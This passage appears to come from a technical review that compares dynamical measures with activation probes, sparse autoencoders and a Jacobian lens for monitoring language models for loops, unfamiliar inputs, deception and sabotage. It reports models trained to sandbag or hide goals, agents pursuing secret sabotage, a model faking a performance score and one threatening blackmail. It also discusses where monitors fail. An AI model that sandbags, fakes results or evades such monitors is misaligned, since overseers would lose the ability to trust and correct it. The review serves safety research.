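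The other measure, *metastability* (M), is the standard deviation over time of the 128 coordinates' synchrony, or how closely they rise and fall in step. Synchrony is calculated at each token, using only fluctuations that take about 7 to 20 tokens per cycle. The composite index Ψ′ is the average of the two scores, each first rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over all the texts in the experiment.

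The five conditions, with 15 texts each, were reasoning prompts, instructions to repeat a word or phrase, reasoning prompts at a temperature of 2.5, and reasoning prompts given to two damaged models. One damaged model had lost 12 of its 16 attention heads in each of the last four layers, and the other had random noise added to the weights of those layers.

The reasoning condition had the highest average index, 0.41. The effect size d in the table is each condition's difference from reasoning, divided by the within-condition standard deviation. The last two columns convert d into the figures needed for monitoring, assuming the index is Gaussian with the same spread in every condition.

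| Condition | Average Ψ′ | Effect size d | Implied AUROC | Implied detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature | −0.19 | 1.82 | 0.90 | 57% |
| Repetition | −0.58 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 23% |
| Pruned heads | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 15% |
| Noisy weights | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 14% |

Only the difference between reasoning and high temperature remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. However, the paper reports a t-statistic of 2.48 for repetition, while its published averages and standard errors imply about 7.9, so repetition may differ from reasoning far more than the reported effect size suggests.

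Even a large difference might come entirely from the text. The recordings come from layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, but the damage is in layers 20 to 23, which can influence earlier layers only through the tokens the model generates. An undamaged GPT-2-medium given the same text would therefore have the same activations in the recorded layers. Temperature also affects only the choice of tokens, so in all five conditions Ψ′ is a statistic of the text, calculated using GPT-2's early and middle layers.

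Simpler statistics would probably separate most of the conditions too. A token whose logit is 5 below that of the most likely token has 0.7% of that token's probability at a temperature of 1, and 13.5% at 2.5. Output entropy should therefore easily reveal high-temperature sampling, and a count of distinct tokens should reveal text that repeats one word. Ugail and Howard tested neither statistic, but they recommend that future work match output entropy between conditions. An operator could find damaged weights by comparing the file with a stored copy or measuring the model's loss on a fixed text.

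The index was fairly stable when Ugail and Howard chose other random coordinates. But in the two earliest recorded layers alone, the model with pruned heads scored 0.44 and the intact one 0.20. They did not report a false-alarm rate or test a second model. The rescaling also makes each text's index depend on the other texts in the experiment, so a monitor would need a fixed reference set.

### Recurrence in reasoning traces

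In *Is my model “mind blurting”?*, Pham, Jafari and Salim (2026) applied recurrence analysis, which Farid had used on GPT-2's repetitive text, to a much larger set of responses. They collected 3,600 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ten for each of 360 logic puzzles in nine sizes.

Besides determinism, Pham and colleagues calculated *laminarity*, the share of close pairs of final-layer states that lie on vertical or horizontal lines in the recurrence plot. Such a line appears when the state stays close to one earlier state for several tokens, which they interpret as stalling. They computed these measures in overlapping windows of 150 tokens, then summarised how each varied over the trace. A classifier used the summaries to predict each puzzle's size and whether the answer was correct. No puzzle appeared in both the training and the test data.

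| Information used | Puzzle size identified | Correctness identified |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 29.0% | 85.6% |
| Recurrence, averaged over the trace | 16.8% | 55.0% |
| Recurrence, change over the trace | 36.9% | 85.0% |

Guessing would give the right size for 11% of the puzzles, so recurrence does carry information about difficulty, and more than trace length does. Some of that information may still come from length, because the slope of a measure over a trace depends on how long the trace is. Pham and colleagues don't report a classifier that uses both recurrence and length.

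Recurrence was no better than token count at finding wrong answers, which matters more for monitoring. Much of the accuracy in predicting correctness also comes from differences in puzzle difficulty. The model solved 94% of the easiest puzzles and 2% of the hardest, so puzzle size alone could predict correctness 78% of the time. A better test would compare correct and incorrect traces among the ten for a single puzzle, to hold difficulty constant.

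Pham and colleagues report accuracy but no false-alarm rate, and they tested only one model, one kind of puzzle and one layer. The choice of layer may matter, since Jaca and colleagues found mostly isolated points in the recurrence plots of shallow layers and much more structure in deeper ones. The calculation also becomes slow for long responses because it compares every pair of tokens, which means about 512 million pairs at the 32,000-token limit Pham and colleagues set.

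### Do internal signs precede a repetition loop?

If a repetition loop appeared in a model's hidden states before it appeared in the text, there would be time to intervene. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* that repetition "emerges early", by which they mean in the model's early layers rather than early in the response. Their method, Tokenwise Residual Comparison, needs the finished output.

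The method looks for a sequence of tokens whose repetitions cover more than half of the output. It then compares what attention or the feed-forward network adds to the residual stream at positions exactly one repetition apart. If there is no such sequence, it compares neighbouring tokens instead. At each layer, it divides the average difference by its value in ordinary responses, then picks the layer where this ratio is low and changes little over the next few layers. That layer was always between 0 and 3 for loops, and was between 9 and 18 for ordinary responses.

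The comparison itself could produce this result. The method compares identical tokens in a loop, but neighbouring tokens, which usually differ, in ordinary text. The first layers have mixed in little context, so they process identical tokens in almost the same way. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out with five harmless responses in which the model described an image and then wrote one word ten times. But in both published examples, the repeated word makes up less than half of the response, so the method still compared neighbouring tokens, most of which differ.

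Their intervention is more informative. At the chosen layer, they shrank 5% of the residual stream's coordinates by about 73%. Averaged over three models that read images and text, the share of looping outputs fell from 86% to 29%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. They had chosen the coordinates using one type of attack, images altered to cause loops. The loop rate fell from 93% to 8% against that attack, and from 81% to 41% against two text attacks they had not used to choose the coordinates.

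A simple ban on repeating sequences of tokens reduced loops to 1.5% and did equally well on the ordinary questions. But those questions need only short answers, and such a ban could do more harm in code or long lists. All the loop rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 outputs per test. Zhang and colleagues also kept only loops of one or two tokens that they had deliberately induced, whereas the typical loop in Farid's experiments was more than 20 tokens long.

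Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Circular Reasoning* for signs that come earlier in time. They built 700 problems that tend to trap reasoning models in loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B looped on 56% of them, compared with 7% of a set of graduate-level questions. The model repeats digits in some loops and whole statements in others.

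To study loops of statements, Duan and colleagues averaged the final-layer states within each sentence and sorted the sentences of a response into 200 clusters. In the example they show, the response began to cycle through the same few clusters while the wording was still changing, and only later repeated itself word for word. They call this cycling a "semantic attractor". It precedes verbatim repetition, but it may also be the start of the failure, since a model that keeps making the same point in new words is already stuck. Words such as "But" and "Wait" also became more frequent just before the loops, so a count of those words is a natural baseline for any alarm based on hidden states.

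Duan and colleagues turn such signs into an alarm with a *cumulative sum*. After each sentence, the standard version of this rule updates

S = max(0, previous S + score − allowance)

and raises an alarm when S crosses a threshold. One suspicious sentence has little effect, but several in a row add up. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, for example, sentences that each score 0.8 trigger the alarm on the fourth.

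For an alarm of this kind, De Negri and colleagues cite early-detection rates of 64% to 76%, false-alarm rates of 24% to 34% and average lead times of roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, which leave ample time to intervene. However, the tests used equal numbers of looping and healthy responses. If 100 of every 10,000 responses looped, the alarm would catch 64 to 76 of them and interrupt about 2,400 to 3,400 healthy responses. The next section covers the comparison with probes at a fixed false-alarm rate.

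### Sensitive inputs are not always unfamiliar

Researchers can label failures such as loops and false answers, but they cannot collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar input in advance, which makes distribution shift harder to detect. A Lyapunov exponent can be computed without such examples, but it measures how sensitive the network is to small changes, and that sensitivity can be just as low on an unfamiliar input as on a familiar one.

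The earlier example of two Gaussian classes, with centres 4 apart and standard deviation 1, shows this. Sensitivity here is the slope of the predicted probability.

| Input | Distance from the nearest class centre | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| At a class centre | 0 | 0.001 |
| Halfway between the centres | 2 | 1.00 |
| 18 units beyond one centre, away from the other class | 18 | Almost 0 |
| On the boundary, 50 units to the side | About 50 | 1.00 |

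The third input is unlike anything in the training data, yet it is less sensitive than a typical member of either class because it lies so far from the decision boundary that no small change can affect the prediction. The second input is a thousand times more sensitive than a class centre but not very unusual. High sensitivity here means that an input is ambiguous. The misclassified digits to which Storm and colleagues' network was most sensitive were also ambiguous, but they came from the same collection as the training images.

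A detector based on distance would flag the third and fourth inputs but not the second, as a detector of unfamiliar inputs should. Distances also have weaknesses in language models, where inputs with very different meanings can have similar vectors.

### Scoring an input by its path through the layers

Mathematical problems illustrate this weakness because very different problems can have the same short answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, therefore looked at how a model's states change on the way to the answer. They trained Llama 2 7B on 360 simple arithmetic word problems, then tested whether they could use these changes to distinguish 240 similar problems from unfamiliar ones.

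For familiar problems, the change from one layer to the next became smaller again in the last part of the network. For unfamiliar problems, it stayed large. Their detector does not use these changes directly, however. It starts from the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a state lies from the average familiar state relative to the familiar states' spread in that direction. In its squared form, a deviation of 10 counts as 100 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but only as 1 where it is 10. If fₗ is the squared distance at layer ℓ, the trajectory score is

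score = average over layers of |fₗ − fₗ₋₁|.

The table compares it with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, and with two detectors that each calculate a single Mahalanobis distance, one from the question and the other from the answer. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar problems flagged as unfamiliar when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

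| Detector (Llama 2 7B) | AUROC, advanced mathematics | False alarms | AUROC, other word problems | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory score | 0.99 | 5% | 0.93 | 28% |
| Perplexity | 0.86 | 53% | 0.59 | 86% |
| Distance of the question | 0.76 | 68% | 0.60 | 85% |
| Distance of the answer | 0.75 | 75% | 0.45 | 86% |

The trajectory score also came first with GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, but by a narrower margin. On the other word problems, its AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the best distance.

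These improvements are large, but they don't show that the shape of the path produces them, because the trajectory score is calculated from distances and uses every layer. Suppose a familiar problem has squared distances of 10, 12, 11 and 13 at four layers, which gives a score of 1.67. If an unfamiliar problem's distances are five times as large at each layer, its score is also five times as large, although its path has the same shape. An input with a distance of 100 at every layer would score 0, however unfamiliar it was. The comparison lacks a baseline that averages the distances over all layers. If that baseline did equally well, the gain would come from reading more layers, as much of it did for the Lyapunov Probes.

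The distances are also hard to estimate. The formula requires the spread in every direction, but a state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates, and 360 examples can show variation in at most 359 directions. The result therefore depends on how one estimates the spread in the remaining directions. Wang and colleagues also support their approach with a theorem, but it assumes that each layer's state is independent of the previous layer's, which is not true of any network with residual connections.

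The trajectory score, used here to detect unfamiliar inputs, was only weakly related to whether the model answered correctly. The rank correlation was about 0.16, which was higher than for the other detectors but far too low to decide which answers to trust.

Later detectors replace the average over layers with other summaries. *EigenTrack* (2025) collects activations from several layers over a sliding window of tokens, describes their spectrum, and tracks its changes with a small recurrent network. The idea is that false statements and unfamiliar inputs make the spectrum closer to that of noise.

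*Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) uses attractors in the strict sense. An autoencoder compresses an input and then reconstructs it. Repeating these two steps applies the same map each time, and that map can have fixed points. The detector follows an input's path under the map and averages the distance from each point on the path to the nearest attractor reached from the training data. It can therefore flag an input that ends at a different attractor or reaches a familiar one by an unusually long route. The paper's histograms show this score separating familiar from unfamiliar data, and compare it with the distance to the nearest training examples. An ordinary language model does not apply the same map at every layer, so the method does not carry over directly.

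### What the tests measured

| Method | Size of the test | Simple baseline | False-alarm rate | Transfer to new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov Probes | Not given | Standard probe, token probability | Not given | 5 to 21 points below probes trained on the new data |
| Composite index | 15 texts per condition | None | Not given | Not tested |
| Recurrence in reasoning | 3,600 traces | Response length | Not given | New puzzles of the same kind |
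| Tokenwise Residual Comparison | Apparently 25 outputs per attack and model | Ban on repeated sequences | Not given, as it raises no alarm | Loop rate halved for new attacks |
| Trajectory score | 240 familiar problems and as many unfamiliar ones | Perplexity, single distances | 5% to 28% for Llama 2 7B | Threshold set separately for each dataset |

Wang and colleagues needed examples of the unfamiliar problems to set the thresholds behind the trajectory score's false-alarm rates. In a second test, they set a threshold using some unfamiliar problems and applied it to others from the same dataset. It caught 95% of the advanced problems and 90% of the other word problems on average, but they did not report how many familiar problems it flagged. An operator who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect would have to set the threshold from familiar inputs alone, for example so that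 it flags 5% of them, and then find out how many unfamiliar inputs it catches.

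## Comparison with monitors that read learned features

An operator can set an alarm threshold on any score, including a Lyapunov exponent or a probe's output. The two kinds of monitor differ in what an alarm means, how much labelled data they need, how much computation they need per token, and how they handle failures for which nobody collected examples in advance. Researchers have tested probes much more thoroughly than dynamical measures on all four points.

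### What an operator learns from an alarm

A jump in a model's exponent means that small changes to the model's current state would now have larger effects. A hijacked agent might cause that, but so might an ambiguous question or a near tie between two wordings, and someone has to read the transcript to find out which. When a deception probe raises an alarm, the operator at least knows to look for deception.

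A probe's label can be misleading because the probe can learn any difference between its two sets of examples. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They noticed that the two datasets also differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A probe that had learned to detect brackets would have passed a test on data with the same formatting difference. An exponent isn't trained on examples, so it avoids this problem, but nothing connects it to harm. Monitors of training that are matched to a known fault fall in between, because they direct an engineer to a component but not to a behaviour.

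### The labels each method needs

Unlike probes, monitors based on Lyapunov exponents don't need labelled failures for training. Both still need a sample of healthy responses to set their thresholds.

Avoiding the need for labelled examples matters less now that language models can write and label them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise requests with serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved the probes significantly.

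Deception is harder to label, because a false statement may be a mistake rather than a lie. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, mostly used transcripts whose text is enough to tell whether a reply is a lie. For example, they took a conversation with an honest or a dishonest answer, added the question "Did you answer accurately?" and recorded both "Yes" and "No" as replies, one of which has to be false. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts, and their probes were still improving with more training data at the largest size they tried.

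Monitors that read learned features can detect lying because people already recognize lies and can label examples of them. A dynamical measure that needs no labels would be most valuable for detecting failures that nobody has thought of.

### The cost of checking one token

In a model with 8 billion weights and 4,096 coordinates in its residual stream, producing one token takes about 8 billion multiplications, one per weight, ignoring the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. A linear probe needs a single dot product, or 4,096 multiplications. Farid's ten rounds of power iteration each run through the layers once forwards and once backwards, so together they take about as much computation as 20 forward passes.

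| Check on one token | Multiplications | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,096 | 0.0000005 |
| Sparse autoencoder with 131,072 entries | 537 million | 0.07 |
| One random nudge, followed to the last layer | 8 billion | 1 |
| Largest exponent, ten rounds | 160 billion | 20 |

By this estimate, the exponent takes about 39 million times as much computation as the probe. The estimate assumes that one nudges only the newest token, which keeps the exponent's computation low. Farid instead treated all the tokens as one state, and repeating that calculation after every token of a 1,000-token response would take about 10,000 times as much computation as writing the response.

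Checking less often reduces the added computation. Calculating one exponent every 64 tokens would increase the computation needed for generation by about 31%. Following a single random perturbation also takes less computation, but it measures typical growth instead of the largest growth. Measuring how sensitive the generated text is takes more, because Jaca and colleagues generate a group of perturbed responses for each prompt. Ten perturbed responses take ten times as much computation as the original.

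Language models used as monitors are another alternative to the exponent. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that these take about a million times as much computation as a probe. But a second copy of the model could process a response in about one pass per token, a twentieth of the computation the exponent needs, and produce a written explanation of its verdict.

### PREWARN: alarms timed against the start of a loop

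Repetition loops are a good test for monitors because they have a clear starting point. De Negri and colleagues used this in PREWARN, an evaluation protocol published in November 2026. They tested it on Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which each wrote ten responses of up to 4,096 tokens to each of 3,630 prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 found the loops and marked their first tokens. People then checked the test responses that had reached the token limit.

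The main probes were linear and read one layer's state at each token. In training, the positive examples began 256 tokens before the loop so that the probes would learn to react before the text repeated. De Negri and colleagues then set each threshold as low as possible while keeping false alarms to at most 5% of healthy validation responses. The limit applies to whole responses, as Gao recommends. With the threshold fixed, they ran the monitor on new responses and compared its first alarm with the first token of the loop.

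They also trained *adapted* probes, which add small trainable components to the layers below the probe. The model that generates the text must stay unchanged, so an adapted probe needs a second pass through those layers.

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping responses in the test | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| AUROC of the simple probe | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| First alarm before the loop, simple probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
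| First alarm before the loop, best-layer adapted probe | 72% | 58% | 39% |
| First alarm before the loop, best untrained baseline | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| First alarm before the loop, random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median first alarm, simple probe | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

The percentages cover only loops that triggered an alarm, which was nearly all of them for the probes. On Apertus and Llama, the simple and adapted probes gave a median warning of 137 to 232 tokens. On Mistral, every probe's median alarm came after the loop had started. De Negri and colleagues suggest that Mistral's activations may contain little or no sign of a loop until it begins. AUROC was above 0.99 for every probe on all three models, so it did not show this difference.

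Loops are rare, so even the good results come with many false alarms. About 3.2% of Apertus's test responses looped. In 10,000 such responses, the simple probe would give early warning of about 210 of the 320 loops and interrupt about 540 healthy responses.

The probes may also seem to predict loops partly because they track response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically began after most healthy responses had ended, so a probe that tracked only length would seem to predict them. Length can't fully explain the Apertus results, because the adapted probes flagged responses that later looped, long before the loop began, at a higher rate than they flagged healthy responses at any of the first 2,048 positions.

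Early warning transferred poorly to new kinds of prompt. On competitive programming and medical questions, neither of which was in the training data, the simple probes for Llama and Mistral still detected almost every loop, but only 20% of first alarms for Llama and 12% for Mistral came before the loop. Adapted probes did better, although their best result, on Apertus, comes from only 24 loops.

Of the six untrained baselines, one checks for the length limit, three count repeated text and two measure the model's confidence in its next token. None is a dynamical measure, though the confidence measures come closest, because a wide logit gap between the top token and its rivals means high confidence. They warned less often than random alarms did. The logit gap that Farid measured would probably also warn too late, since it grows as the loop repeats. A measure based on hidden states might do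 better, and PREWARN could test one without changes, because it accepts any score computed at each token.

### Probes on deception they have not seen

The lies researchers can easily collect come from models they have told to lie, but operators worry more about a model that has learned to hide something. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on both kinds of model.

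In the first test, 31 open models answered trivia questions under various instructions to lie. In the second, 13 fine-tuned models each kept a secret, such as deliberately doing badly on mathematics questions in English. These models mentioned the secret in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers, which is good evidence that they were lying.

Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, for which chance is 0.5. The three detectors that read activations or token probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on instructed lies, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on trained ones. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this test favours it because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to verify the lies.

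They also corrected a well-known report that a linear probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. The published code had set the threshold incorrectly, and the corrected figure was 73.2%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on seven of these fine-tuned models and one of their own. Their probe was a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens at once, and they trained it on FIBS, which contains none of the hidden goals. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models and just above 0.80 for two others. The earlier results used a different metric, so it is hard to say exactly how much of this is progress. They also tried a simpler method, asking each model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies. This did as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908.

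The exception was the model that underperformed in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. This rose to 0.93 after an example of the hidden behaviour appeared in the model's context. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the model did not "believe" it had the goal when they first asked. The eighth model secretly promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. When its instructions described the user as a free customer, the probe caught 2% of its denials. An audit can therefore miss a goal that is inactive at the time.

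The probes transferred better to sabotage by agents. In 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which an agent does an ordinary task and may also secretly pursue a harmful one, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that was given only the agent's actions. The gap was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate. Across two sets of scenarios, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. However, the agents had instructions to carry out the secret task, and Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test data.

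The high-stakes probes did worse at such a strict limit. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues on data from new sources, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes requests at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the best language model caught 55%. They therefore suggest using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a language model. This combination beat either method alone using the same amount of compute.

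Deception probes may be unable to detect some failures. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that these probes rely on a conflict between a model's real and stated aims. A model that sincerely holds a harmful aim has no such conflict.

### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

Sparse autoencoders seem to be a compromise between exponents and probes. If their features match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few of them should not depend on accidental patterns in the data and should work better on unfamiliar inputs.

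Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether classifiers built on autoencoder features improve on ordinary methods across 113 classification tasks. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary methods, then repeated the choice with the autoencoder classifiers added. The second round selected an autoencoder classifier for 14 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. Adding these classifiers also gave no consistent gain when there were few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in another language, ordinary probes usually did better than autoencoder classifiers.

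Smith and colleagues found the same with harmful requests. They trained on some *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and tested on others. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect on both. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data, and about 20 features could fit it but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap. Linear probes also got worse when they read the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, so the reconstruction must lose some of the relevant information.

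Newer training methods have narrowed the gap between sparse autoencoders and probes. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports much better results on unfamiliar data, though probes on the original activations still do better. In the experiments of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), linear probes and sparse autoencoders both failed on combinations of familiar features that were withheld from training. A probe trained on deception and medical advice only separately might therefore miss deceptive medical advice.

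Feature names are still useful for finding mistakes in a dataset. Smith and colleagues found the brackets that gave away the class by looking at which autoencoder features separated their classes. An exponent could not have revealed the brackets because it has no named parts to inspect.

### The Jacobian lens: dynamical directions with words attached

The Jacobian lens takes its labels from the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start with the Jacobian that describes how a small change to one token's state at a given layer alters the final-layer state, both at that token and at every later one. They average these Jacobians over token positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J per layer. A language model turns its final state into token scores by multiplying it by an output matrix W,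 which has one row per token. Apart from normalisation, the lens scores a state h by

scores = W · J · h,

and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the state.

The score for a single word is v · h, where v is that word's row of W · J. This has the same form as a linear probe, but the weights come from Jacobians instead of labelled examples. Once J is available, checking one word takes as little compute as running a probe. Ranking 128,000 tokens at one layer of the 8-billion-weight model above would take about 7% of the compute of a forward pass.

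Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes several uses of its lens in monitoring. When Claude Opus 4.6 edited a file to fake a better performance score, "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. In a model trained to write sabotaged code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of answers that looked unremarkable. In a staged blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the patterns for these words from its activations, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

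Such interventions are better evidence than the words alone, because they show that the model uses what the lens reads. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split its internal representation of each item into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they swapped in that part from another item's representation, the other item was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

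The theory of Ostrow and colleagues explains which directions the lens picks out. For a nudge of length 1 in direction v, the length of J · v is the product of three factors:

length of J · v = a · ρ_τ · ρ_c.

Here a is the average size of the nudge's effect on the final layer. If T layers remain, (ln a)/T is a finite-time Lyapunov exponent for that direction. The other two factors are between 0 and 1. *Lag coherence*, ρ_τ, is high if the effect stays similar from one later token to the next, and *context coherence*, ρ_c, is high if the effect is similar in different texts.

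Suppose a nudge in one direction grows tenfold over 16 layers, but its effects in different texts mostly cancel, so that ρ_τ = 1 and ρ_c = 0.1. A nudge in a second direction grows only threefold, but both coherences are 0.9. The first direction has twice the exponent of the second (0.14 against 0.07), but its weight in the lens is lower (1 against 2.4).

The words enter through the singular vectors of J. Each singular value sᵢ belongs to an input direction vᵢ and the output direction uᵢ that it produces. The lens direction for a token whose row in W is w is

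Σᵢ sᵢ · (uᵢ · w) · vᵢ.

A dynamical direction therefore contributes strongly to a word's direction if J stretches it a lot and its output resembles that word. This gives a readable label to a direction of growth that would otherwise have none.

The theory also explains why lens directions can account for so little of the variance. A direction's variance across inputs does not indicate how strongly it affects the output. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is trained to reconstruct activations, which favours high-variance directions. This could be one reason its reconstructions lose information that probes need.

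Ostrow and colleagues tested their predictions on two-layer transformers that had learned to track artificial hidden states. When the researchers made some states last longer than others, or shift less from one token to the next, the lens ranked those states higher in nearly every run, as predicted. They have not yet tested the ranking in a real language model.

The lens's bias toward consistent effects is also a weakness for monitoring. A harmful plan whose internal signal matters only in one rare context would have low context coherence, so the lens might barely detect it. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants that pick up rapidly changing information, but these have also been tested only in toy settings. The basic lens is also limited to single-token concepts, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

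The lens also does not measure how sensitive the model is to the current input, because J is the same for every input and only the state h changes. The averaging that makes the directions readable removes the variation that an exponent might use to flag a strange input. Anthropic's examples are also individual cases without a false-alarm rate. An operator would still have to choose which words should raise an alarm, and "fraud" would presumably appear in many harmless conversations about fraud.

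### No direct contest so far

Nobody seems to have compared a Lyapunov exponent with a probe on deception or *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). Despite their name, the Lyapunov Probes for false answers don't compute a Lyapunov exponent.

The materials for such a test already exist. Hollinsworth and colleagues have released FIBS and their probes, and De Negri and colleagues have released PREWARN. An exponent computed every 64 tokens could still provide a useful warning of a loop if it changed as early as the probes' outputs did on Apertus and Llama.

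A fair comparison on deception would need reasonably large models. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found in *Caught in the Act* that linear probes detected deceptive arguments no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy reached 70% to 80% above 7 billion parameters and over 90% in reasoning models of that size. Farid's exponents come from models with at most 160 million parameters, where even a good deception probe would probably fail.

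The model that does badly in mathematics would be an especially informative test because the probe struggled with it and it underperforms only in English. Researchers could ask it the same questions in English and French, compute the exponents for both, and do the same with the original model to control for the effect of language. If the gap between the languages were clearly larger in the sandbagging model, the exponent would have detected something that the probe missed in the model's denials.
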